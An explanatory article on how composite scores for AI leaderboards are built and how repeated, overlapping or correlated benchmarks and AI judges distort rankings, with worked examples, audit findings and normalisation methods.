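# Composite Scores for AI Systems: Repeated Tests, Gaming and Deduplication

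## How a composite score is built and how a repeated test changes it

A composite score combines several test results into one number by a fixed rule. In artificial intelligence, the results usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of grading the answers. Leaderboards are public tables that rank AI systems by their composite scores. Indices of competitiveness or sustainability score countries in a similar way, and statisticians had identified many of the weaknesses of these indices before anyone ranked a language model. One weakness is that if two tests repeat each other, whatever they measure counts for more than the designer intended, which can change the ranking even though no system got better or worse.

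### Components, weights and averages

A component is an input to a composite score, and may be a whole benchmark, a single test item, a metric or a judge's rating. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes how a designer builds the composite score. The designer first chooses a set of tasks that each give every system a score, then chooses an aggregation rule that combines a system's task scores into a single score.

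The most common way to combine component scores is a weighted average. The designer gives each component a weight, a number for how much it should count. A system's composite score is the sum of its component scores, each multiplied by its weight, divided by the total of the weights. Without the division, the result is a weighted sum. A component's weight share is its weight divided by the total of the weights. The component scores must be on a common scale, such as 0 to 100, and converting them takes additional work.

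Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of language models, describes how it builds its Intelligence Index in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Within the categories, evaluations have different weights. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, counts for 15% of the index, while AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business apps, counts for 5%. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, compared with half a point for the same gain on AutomationBench-AA. AA-Omniscience contributes two components based on the same 3,000 questions, with accuracy weighted at 10% and the absence of hallucinated answers at 5%.

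Many designers weight every variable equally. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for ranking countries, points out that this is still a choice of weights. It adds that if a designer groups the variables and weights each one equally, groups with more variables get more weight.

Why reduce everything to one number at all? Mostly for practical reasons. The OECD lists ease of reading among the advantages, along with the public attention that a bottom line attracts. AI adds a reason of its own: single benchmarks go stale quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most become too easy within months or a few years, and that two models with no benchmark in common cannot be compared directly. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts models and benchmarks on one scale to get round both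 problems. There is money in the ranking too, since leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, a finding cited by Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

The long-standing objection to composite scores is that the weights are arbitrary and that a good total can hide a serious failing. Nobody has really answered it. The OECD concedes that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and asks for transparency about the weights rather than proof that they are correct.

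### One maths test, entered twice

Take two models and three equally weighted tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Maths | Code | Law | Average | Average with maths entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66.7 | 65 |

B leads by 3.3 points. Suppose someone then adds a second copy of the maths test. Each model gets the same result on the copy as on the original, so the copy adds no new information about either model. But A's scores are now 90, 90, 50 and 50, and B's are 60, 60, 70 and 70, so A leads 70 to 65.

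The weight share of maths is what moved. With n equally weighted tests, each has a share of 1/n. Add k copies of one test and the list has n + k entries, of which k + 1 are that test. Its share is then

(k + 1) / (n + k)

and every other test shrinks from 1/n to 1/(n + k). Here n is 3 and k is 1, so maths goes from a third to a half, and code and law drop to a quarter each.

If s is the share of maths in the composite, code and law split the remaining 1 − s. How they split it doesn't matter, because each model scores the same on both. A's average is 90s + 50(1 − s) = 50 + 40s, and B's is 60s + 70(1 − s) = 70 − 10s, so A is ahead when s is greater than 0.4. With one test per subject, s is 0.33, just below that threshold. Adding one copy of the maths test raises s to 0.5, which puts A ahead. A second copy raises s to 0.6, and A leads 74 to 64. As more copies are added, the composite scores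 approach the maths scores alone, 90 for A and 60 for B.

A leads by 30 points on maths and trails by 20 on the rest, so it draws level when maths makes up 20/(30 + 20) = 0.4 of the composite. The larger a model's lead on the repeated test, the less that test's share has to grow to put the model ahead.

A single copy has less effect when the list of tests is longer. With ten tests, the first copy raises the copied test's share of the score from 10% to about 18%. If B kept its 20-point lead on all nine other tests, A would tie B at five copies and pass it at six.

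If one model beats another on every test, repeating a test cannot change their order, because any positive weights give the same winner. Repetition can change the order only when each model is stronger on different tests. Ho and colleagues found such differences in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern on GeoBench. A second coding test and a second image test would therefore favour different companies.

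### Inflation of the level and inflation of the share

Suppose the leaderboard adds up the scores instead of averaging them. Before the maths test is copied, A has 190 points and B has 200. Afterwards, A has 280 and B has 260. The copy raises the total of any model that scores above zero on maths. This inflation of the level makes B's rise from 200 last month to 260 look like progress, and it means that totals from the old list of tests can't be fairly compared with totals from the new one.

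Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight keeps the averages between 0 and 100, however many tests the list has. People call this step normalisation, meaning that the weights are rescaled to a fixed total. Rescaling the scores themselves is a separate operation, also called normalisation.

Dividing by the number of tests does not correct the repeated test's inflated share of the score. One extra copy changes a model's average by (x − m)/(n + 1), where x is its score on the copied test, m is its old average and n is the old number of tests. The average therefore rises if the model scored above its own average on that test and falls if it scored below. Model A gains 26.7/4, or 6.7 points, and model B loses 6.7/4, or 1.7 points.

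Repeating tests can raise the totals without changing any test's share of the score. If somebody copies all three tests once, the totals double to 380 and 400, the averages stay the same, and B still leads. When every model has taken every test, a sum and an average always rank the models identically, because dividing all the totals by the same number cannot reorder them. Switching from a sum to an average therefore brings the scores back under 100 but does not correct a distorted ranking.

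Redundancy inflation is the extra influence that something gains when several components measure it. It also occurs in composite scores that aren't averages. Ho and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating a model's capability to its expected score, and estimate capability from all the curves together. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty has much the same effect as doubling its weight, even though the answers to the individual questions don't change.

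### Four kinds of repetition

Two components of a composite are exact duplicates if every system gets the same result on both. A composite rarely lists the same benchmark twice, but single questions do appear in more than one of its benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gives an example from the OpenVLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that read images by their average score on eight benchmarks. One of the eight, MMStar, takes 345 of its 1,500 items from another, MathVista. Lin and Lin found one question about a timetable in both, with the same picture and the same four choices, so it counts twice in the published average. MMStar as a whole is not a duplicate of MathVista, since its other 1,155 items come from elsewhere.

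A near-duplicate test differs slightly from the original but measures almost the same thing. For example, someone might reword the maths problems and change the numbers. If A then scores 88 on the new version and B scores 61, A still has the higher composite score, 69.5 to 65.3. A search for identical columns of results would not detect the repeat.

A relabelled test is an existing test under another name or category, such as the maths test included again as "quantitative reasoning". If all tests are weighted equally, the new label doesn't affect the composite. The label matters when the designer has fixed the weight of each category. For example, if maths, code and law each count for a third, a copy filed under maths leaves the maths share at a third, and B stays ahead. If the copy is filed under law instead, it takes half of law's third, so maths questions make up half of the composite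 and A again leads 70 to 65.

Components of a composite score can rise and fall together across systems even if they have no content in common. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 averaged six benchmarks, including BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, an exam in fourteen subjects. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between these two across 4,576 models, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. In the limiting case, where two indicators with weights w1 and w2 measure a single dimension, the OECD notes that this dimension gets a weight of w1 + w2. On this leaderboard, that would be a third of the total instead of the sixth the designer had allotted.

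When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. This is weaker evidence of double counting than it looks, because the top of the leaderboard was already unstable. The leader also changed in 38% of their trials with random weights.

Real cases don't always fit one of these names. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models can call outside software correctly. Sha and Zhao found that its twenty categories form seven groups based on their results, the largest with six members. Another group contains simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, which Sha and Zhao regard as one skill in three languages. Results in these categories correlate at 0.84, which leaves some room for real differences between the languages. The categories also use different questions, so they are not relabelled copies.

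Correlation alone can't show whether a designer has counted something twice. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports positive rank correlations between all pairs of twelve benchmarks, with a mean of 0.487, but the twelve are clearly not all the same test. The OECD gives the example of two measures of business technology, the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website. These correlated at 0.88 in 2003, yet a designer may well want both because they measure different aspects of adoption. Whether to treat tests as duplicates depends on what they contain and what the score is for, as well as on how closely their results correlate.

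### Who adds the repetition, and when it is gaming

Designers repeat tests without meaning to. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on training a language model, says they tend to inherit their suites by convention. Its researchers tried choosing from 44 candidate evaluations purely by how many of 24 published model reports used each one. The resulting suite kept every family of near-duplicates in the pool. Choosing by popularity brings in repetition because a well-known test and its variants are often popular together.

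A designer's choice of test items changes the results even when no test is repeated. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean across different mixes of test items. For comparison, B's original lead over A was 3.3 points.

Developers of AI systems can also affect a composite score because they often choose which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks on which Indian models do best. The reason is probably harmless, since top models now score so high on these tests that the results no longer distinguish them. But a developer may also leave out a benchmark for cost, strategy or positioning, and an outsider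 can't always tell which. If a leaderboard averages whatever each developer reports, the developer's choice of results determines how much weight each subject gets. A's developer could publish two maths results alongside code and law and average 70, while B's developer, who publishes each test once, stays at 66.7.

On some leaderboards, members of the public submit prompts, two models answer each one, and an Elo-type rating system, borrowed from chess, turns the wins and losses into a ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp et al., 2025) shows that such ratings are sensitive to redundant prompts and can reinforce biases in the data, "intentional or accidental". The effect is the same whether one person submits a riddle a thousand times or a thousand people each submit a similar one.

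Results added in good faith can also shift the shares. Lin and Lin started with 148 benchmarks whose scores came from developers, then added Artificial Analysis's own measurements of thirteen of them. Under equal weighting, those thirteen benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 33.8% to 44.1%. The additions are replicates, meaning fresh measurements of something already measured. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, independent new measurements reduced the error in the estimated abilities, while copies left it unchanged. Removing the replicates to restore the old shares would lose that information, so some remedies keep every result and divide the weight among them.

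None of these cases requires bad faith. Gaming here means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Gordienko and colleagues define it by intent, as strategic action to improve a specific model's leaderboard position. The shared questions on the OpenVLM Leaderboard favour models that happen to be good at them, and there is no sign that anyone put them there for that purpose. They still distort the ranking through the same arithmetic as deliberate copying would, and an auditor can correct the shares without establishing a motive.

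Repeating a test is only one way to game a composite score. According to Gordienko and colleagues, the most direct way is to train a model on the benchmark's own data. Suppose B's developer does this with the maths test and raises B's score on it from 60 to 90. B's average rises from 66.7 to 76.7, but each test still appears once and counts for a third of the average, so there is no duplicate to remove.

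## Deciding whether two tests measure the same thing

To correct a repeated test's share of the weight, an auditor first has to find the repeat. The obvious place to start is the questions. If they don't show whether the tests measure the same thing, the auditor can compare the tests' descriptions, then systems' scores on them, and then what the scores still have in common after removing the effect of general ability.

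### Shared questions and shared sources

Two benchmarks overlap if they contain the same question with the same answer choices. An auditor can find these overlaps without statistics by searching for matching text and images. Reading the benchmarks' papers also turns up overlaps that a search misses, such as reformatted questions.

Published papers showed from the start that MMStar and MathVista, two of the eight benchmarks in the OpenVLM Leaderboard's average, overlap. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, describes how its researchers pooled 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks, discarded those that more than two of eight language models could answer without the picture, and picked 1,500 by hand from the remaining 11,607. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) gives the breakdown by source, and *VLMEvalKit*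 (2024), which describes the software behind the leaderboard, lists the eight benchmarks in the average.

| Source of MMStar's items | Items | Also in the leaderboard average? |
|---|---|---|
| SEEDBench | 424 | No |
| MMBench | 366 | Yes |
| MathVista | 345 | Yes |
| AI2D | 196 | Yes |
| MMMU | 100 | Yes |
| ScienceQA | 69 | No |

Two thirds of MMStar, 1,007 items, comes from other benchmarks in the same average. The 641 items from MathVista, AI2D and MMMU are likely repeats, because MMStar and the leaderboard use the same portions of those benchmarks. The other 366 come from the development portion of MMBench, while the leaderboard uses the test portion, so they are probably similar to the leaderboard's questions but not copies of them.

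Each benchmark counts for an eighth of the average. The leaderboard's version of MathVista has 1,000 questions, so each counts for 1/8,000 of the average. MMStar has 1,500, so each counts for 1/12,000. A question in both counts for 1/8,000 + 1/12,000 = 1/4,800, or 1.67 times as much as a question that appears only in MathVista. As a result, MathVista's questions together make up 15.4% of the average instead of 12.5%. This distortion is small compared with entering a whole test twice, and it would only reorder models that are already close. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) still compares models on the same eight-benchmark average, seventeen months after MMStar came out.

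Some questions are borrowed more than once. According to *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), MathVista takes its 6,141 problems from 28 older datasets and three new ones. *MMEvalPro* (2024) describes a benchmark that in turn takes 540 questions from the 1,000-question version of MathVista that the leaderboard uses. A suite that includes one of the older datasets, MathVista and this later benchmark could therefore contain some questions three times. To handle this overlap, Lin and Lin record where each benchmark's questions come from and put benchmarks with shared sources into one family. When they test how well some benchmarks predict others, they hold out whole families at a time.

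None of this helps when two teams write separate questions that test the same skill. No search for shared items will connect them.

### Similar descriptions and similar wording

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings end up close together. Lin and Lin embedded a description of each of their 148 benchmarks and measured the angle between each pair. They use the distances to set weights, but they treat closeness only as a sign of related content and assess separately whether the measurements depend on each other. Their caution makes sense, because anyone who relabels a test can also rewrite its description, and the copy's embedding will then be further from the original's.

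Embedding the questions themselves avoids the problem of rewritten descriptions, but wording can mislead too. "In which year did the First World War begin?" and "In which year did the First World War end?" differ by one word, and a model may well answer one correctly but not the other. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built a test set called RedundantQA around this problem. Each reference question comes with two paraphrases that draw on the same knowledge and two look-alikes that share much of the wording but have different answers. A method that groups questions by surface wording will group the look-alikes with the paraphrases.

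Their own method compares how a model responds. For two questions, it takes the model's probability distributions over the answer text, p and q, and computes

similarity = exp(−(τ/2) × [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)])

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 when the distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. Because the calculation depends on the model, two models can produce different groupings of the same questions, which is awkward for a leaderboard designer who needs one list of duplicates for everybody.

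According to Lin and Lin, Siska and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that accounting for correlations between test prompts can change how models rank, and that similarity of meaning is one of the factors behind those correlations.

Benchmarks that cover the same subject can still rank models differently. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four maths benchmarks for models that read images, using 37 models. The rankings agreed less than the shared subject would suggest. MathVista agreed least with the others because 30% to 40% of its questions fall outside traditional maths, such as those about charts, scientific figures and everyday pictures. When Zhang and colleagues removed the general picture questions, MathVista's correlation with the other three rose significantly. A designer who looked only at the descriptions would have merged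 MathVista with the other maths tests, and one who looked only at the correlations would have kept it as a separate skill, without noticing in either case that it mixes maths questions with other kinds.

### Scores that rise and fall together

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy*, from August 2026, applies the score check to tests of how well models reason about space and objects, as robots need to do. The researchers began with 51 benchmarks and 152 models, and kept 12 benchmarks and the 51 models with scores on at least eight of them. They took 405 results from model cards and papers and ran another 159 evaluations themselves, filling 564 of the 612 cells in the table.

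They then computed rank correlations, so that differences in difficulty between the tests would not matter. Two pairs stood out for their high correlations. EmbSpatial, which tests spatial relations from a first-person view, and CV-Bench, which tests depth and counting, correlated at 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, in which the model has to point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.860. These figures are imprecise because they come from only about 50 models. The 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.93 for the first pair and 0.73 to 0.93 for the second.

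A pairwise check can miss a test that several others reproduce jointly, so the researchers also predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. For models left out of the fit, they could predict 73% of the variance in Where2Place's scores but only 32% for RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes. EmbSpatial belongs to the most correlated pair in the suite, yet the other eleven benchmarks predicted only 46% of the variance in its scores. The two methods may disagree partly because the pairwise check uses ranks, which ignore how far apart the models are, while the regression takes those distances into account.

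To see how the repetition affected the ranking, the researchers replaced each of the two pairs with the average of its two columns. Pointing's share of the weight fell from two twelfths to one tenth. Of the 51 models, 22 moved three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. The researchers don't claim the merged ranking is the correct one, since merging is also a choice.

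A correlation of 0.876 doesn't prove that EmbSpatial and CV-Bench are the same test. Stronger models do better on nearly everything, so tests of unrelated skills correlate too. Suppose each test's score, on a standard scale, is

score = a × (general ability) + (something unique to that test)

and the unique parts have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between any two tests is then a². If a is 0.7, every pair correlates at 0.49, which is almost exactly the mean of 0.487 in the audit. Twelve tests of separate skills could produce that mean, as long as each skill depended on general ability to this degree. If a is 0.9, every pair correlates at 0.81, and even two tests of separate skills would pass the 0.8 mark that set the audit's two pairs apart.

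The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are included. Zhang and colleagues correlated the sub-tests of MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, separately for the 50 best and the 50 worst models. Among the worst, most pairs correlated above 0.6, clearly higher than among the best. The researchers think this is because weak models improve at everything at once, and they advise leaving out models that do badly across the board. This advice is reasonable, but restricting the range of ability lowers correlations for purely statistical reasons, so a low correlation among top models is weak evidence that the skills are separate.

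### What is left after removing general ability

If general ability explains why unrelated tests correlate, the natural next step is to subtract it. For ordinary linear correlations, the part that remains between tests x and y, once g (general ability) is held fixed, is the partial correlation:

(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

If two tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability, their correlation after controlling for general ability is 0.58. It falls to almost zero if they correlate at 0.72 with each other and at 0.85 with general ability.

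The measure of general ability has to come from outside the suite, because an estimate made from the suite will include whatever its tests share. The physical AI audit used nine general benchmarks, including a document-reading test, the text-only exam MMLU-Pro and two ratings from human preferences. It adjusted all twelve physical benchmarks for general ability and correlated what was left. The mean absolute correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 out of 66 to 6.

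| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.656 | 0.613 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.002 | −0.363 |

The two pairs that the researchers had merged kept most of their correlation after the adjustment for general ability, which is much better evidence of repetition than the raw correlations. On raw scores, ERQA, which tests reasoning for robots, correlates more strongly with EmbSpatial than with MindCube, which shows the same scene from several views. The adjustment leaves ERQA's correlation with MindCube nearly intact but removes most of its correlation with EmbSpatial. A designer who merged tests in order of raw correlation would therefore have merged the wrong pair first. VSI-Bench and BLINK look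 unrelated on raw scores, but among models of equal general ability, those that do better on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning in video, tend to do worse on BLINK, which tests comparing several images.

These adjusted figures are rough because many models lacked scores on some of the nine general benchmarks, and the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. When they used no estimates and only the 32 models with at least four of the nine scores, the figure for ERQA and EmbSpatial fell from 0.197 to −0.095. The figures for the surviving pairs barely changed. The nine general benchmarks also contain some repetition, since they include both MMMU and MMStar.

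A straight-line adjustment also fits badly when a test is so easy or so hard that scores cluster at one end. Lin and Lin instead fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, as Ho and colleagues do. The difference between a model's actual and predicted scores can then serve as the adjusted score.

### The effective number of tests, and why Cronbach's alpha misses copies

Auditors often want one figure for how much repetition a list contains. Take n tests on a standard scale, with an average correlation of r between pairs. The variance of their mean is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the variance of the mean of m independent tests is 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

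m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

m equals n if the tests are independent (r = 0), and 1 if they are all copies of one test (r = 1). For the twelve physical AI benchmarks, r is 0.487, so m is 12/(1 + 11 × 0.487) = 12/6.357, or about 1.9. Adding more tests of the same sort would barely raise m, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 2.05.

The formula treats everything the tests share as repetition, including general ability, which a designer may want to measure. Its result therefore doesn't mean that ten of the twelve tests are useless. With the adjusted figure of 0.250, m rises to 3.2. The true value of m is somewhat higher, because 0.250 is an average that ignores minus signs.

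The audit's selection procedure also suggests that RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place overlap. It adds benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of (spread of scores across models) × (share of variance that the benchmarks already chosen can't predict). The first four picks were RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK, which together reached 78.5% of the total for all twelve. Where2Place has the second-widest spread of scores in the suite, but it wasn't picked in any of the three rounds after the first because RefSpatial-Bench had already been chosen.

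Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach set out in 1951, is a common figure for the reliability of a test made of several parts. For scores on a standard scale it is

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1)r)

or r times the effective number of tests. People sometimes use it to check for repetition, and it is the wrong tool. Take three tests that all correlate at 0.30 with each other, and add exact copies of one of them.

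| Copies added | Average correlation | Effective number | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.78 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.64 | 0.84 |

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable, so adding a single copy of a test takes this list from failing to passing. The copy raises alpha, which increases when the parts agree, but lowers the effective number because an equal-weighted average now gives more weight to one test. A very high alpha doesn't show that a list contains copies either. The physical AI suite would score 0.92, and general ability accounts for much of that.

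*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) used alpha and a table of pairwise correlations to check for redundancy in a composite of three measures of how economically organisations use AI. Alpha was −0.70 and the strongest correlation between any two measures was −0.41, so clearly none of the three is a copy of another. But alpha would not have exposed a copy. With the measures on a standard scale, the published correlations give an alpha of −1.09, and adding an exact copy of one measure, the cache hit rate, raises it only to −0.27, still far too low to suggest repetition. The table would immediately show a correlation of 1 between the copy and the original.

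### New names and reworded items

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley gave the name "jangle fallacy" to the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. Someone who enters an existing maths test again as "quantitative reasoning" is relying on others to make this assumption. An exact relabelled copy is easy to catch because its results are identical to the original's. Overlap is harder to detect between separately written tests that are presented as measuring different abilities. According to the audit, the report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives results on four pointing tests: Point-Bench, RefSpatial, RoboSpatial-Pointing and Where2Place.

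"Physical AI" may be partly a new name for general skill with images and text. The researchers computed the first principal component of the twelve benchmarks, the weighted combination that captures the most variance (here 55.2%). Across 32 models, it correlated at 0.952 with the first principal component of the nine general benchmarks. On this evidence, the suite mainly measures that general skill. It also measures something else, since three of the top ten models in the audit's final ranking had special training for physical tasks, and one of them, a small model, outranked much larger ones.

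The opposite mistake, treating two things as the same because they share a name, is the jingle fallacy. Grouping MathVista with the maths tests is an example.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who worked on the statistics of personality tests, coined the term "bloated specific" for a narrow topic that looks like a broad ability because a test asks about it repeatedly. If a test contains ten rewordings of one question about a train timetable, models that can read the timetable will get all ten right and the others will get all ten wrong. The items will correlate almost perfectly, even after an adjustment for general ability, and alpha will be close to 1. Any statistical search for distinct abilities will find a strong one, even though the items share only a timetable. The groups of paraphrases in RedundantQA are small bloated specifics that Uzunoğlu and colleagues made on purpose.

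A correlation that survives the adjustment therefore shows that two tests share something specific, but not what it is or how broad it is. For example, ten of the twelve physical AI benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the other two, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, ask for image coordinates. The researchers conclude that this pointing pair measures the same specific ability. Some models might also just be better at giving coordinates in the right format, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. A result from outside the group could separate them, such as whether a robot that uses the model picks up the right object. The researchers acknowledge that none of the twelve benchmarks measures success on a physical system. The shared factor counts twice under either explanation, so the weight shares stay the same, but which explanation is right matters when the designer decides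 how much weight the factor deserves.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Some components of a composite score are ratings from AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Designers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out, but errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. The effective number has a clearer meaning for judges than for tests, because nobody wants to measure the errors that judges share.

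The problem predates language models. In *SPOCC*, Albardan, Klein and Colot (2019) proposed that when a system combines the outputs of several classifiers, a classifier that always agrees with another should have no influence on the result. They conceded that this rule rarely applies, because identical classifiers seldom occur in practice, although highly dependent ones are very common.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. Each judge's errors were recorded as a column of 1,000 ones and zeros, one for each sentence pair. The columns correlated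 at 0.391 on average, so the nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Hard questions make judges fail together, just as general ability makes tests correlate. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors within those groups reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so item difficulty explains little of the original correlation. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

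When all nine models reject the majority label, the label itself may be wrong, which probably explains some of the shared errors on ambiguous sentences. But the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on all four datasets, including one where the panel agreed with the human majority 88.7% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports much the same figure for judges that check product labels for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations, which include the same models with different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still beat every individual judge, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful. Whether it is also depends on how far ahead the best judge is. Errors correlated at 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different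 families, so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt. But even if every judge came from a different family, a correlation of 0.34 would limit a panel of any size to 1/0.34, or about 2.9 effective votes.

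## Normalising scores and choosing how to combine them

An auditor who knows which tests overlap still has to correct the composite. Designers usually normalise the component scores before combining them. The usual methods correct for differences in units, difficulty or guessing, but not for repetition, because they treat a copied test exactly as they treat the original.

### Rescaling the scores

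Making the weights sum to one keeps the composite on the same scale as its components, but a maths test that would otherwise get a third of the weight still gets half if it is entered twice. The other methods change the scores rather than the weights.

Min-max normalisation gives the worst system on each test 0 and the best 1, and places the rest in between:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Min-max normalisation, (x − min) / (max − min), puts components with different units on one scale. Wong and colleagues use it in their index of how economically organisations use AI. For measures where a high value is bad, they replace the numerator with max − x, so that the best organisation always gets 1. If every organisation has the same value on a measure, the denominator is zero and they give them all 0.5.

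With only models A and B on the leaderboard, the better model on each test gets 1 and the other gets 0.

| | Maths | Code | Law | Average | With one maths copy | With two maths copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On the raw scores, one copy was enough to put A ahead. Here it takes two, because min-max gives A's 30-point lead in maths no more weight than B's 20-point lead in code. Min-max does not always take more copies than the raw average. If A had led by only 10 points in maths, it would have taken four copies to put A ahead on the raw average, but still only two with min-max.

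Min-max also allows a new entrant to change the order of the existing models. Suppose somebody enters a weak model, C, which scores 60 in maths and 0 in code and law. The range in code and law now runs from 0 to 70, so A's 50 becomes 0.71 instead of 0. A now averages 0.81 and overtakes B, which stays at 0.67, although neither model changed and nobody repeated a test. The OECD's handbook warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores in this way, and that the method can also exaggerate small differences on a test where all the results are close together.

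A range fixed in advance avoids this problem, but some measures have no natural maximum. For these, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the top of the scale at 1.25 times the best result so far. The current leader therefore gets 80 out of 100, and a new leader would lower everybody else's score.

Standard scores use the average and the spread of the results instead of the two extremes:

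z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A standard score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average system. With only A and B, each score is 1 or −1, and the outcome is the same as with min-max. B leads without copies, one copy gives a tie, and two copies put A ahead. Adding model C also puts A ahead of B under standard scores, by 0.25.

Subtracting the guessing baseline corrects for marks that a system could get by chance. If random guessing earns a fraction g of the marks, the corrected score is

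x′ = (x − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the law test is multiple choice with four options, so g is 0.25. A's 50 becomes 33.3 and B's 70 becomes 60. B then leads 63.3 to 57.8 overall, but adding one copy of the maths test puts A ahead, 65.8 to 62.5. A designer can also correct the top of the scale. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had errors in 43% of its questions in Tiers 1 to 3, according to *Included benchmarks*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI documents the tests behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI therefore rescales these scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 1. A raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

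Min-max, standard scores and baseline subtraction all have the form (x − c)/d. Subtracting c changes every system's score by the same amount, so it can't reorder them. Dividing by d affects the ranking in the same way as dividing the test's weight by d. In the law example d is 0.75, so each raw point on the law test counts a third more after the correction. Rescaling therefore changes the weights, whether or not the designer intends it. A copy of a test has the same c and d as the original, so it gets the same new weight, and adding k copies still multiplies the test's influence by k + 1. None of these methods can detect the copies, because each uses only one test's scores at a time.

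### Placing easy and hard tests on one scale

Standard scores break down when different models take different tests. If only the strongest models attempt a hard test, an average result among them becomes 0, and so does an average result on an easy test that only weak models took. Response curves are meant to solve this. The version that Ho and colleagues introduced gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

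score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If two tests have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 150, a model that scores 73% on the easier test and a model that scores 27% on the harder one both have a capability of 140, although their raw scores are 46 points apart.

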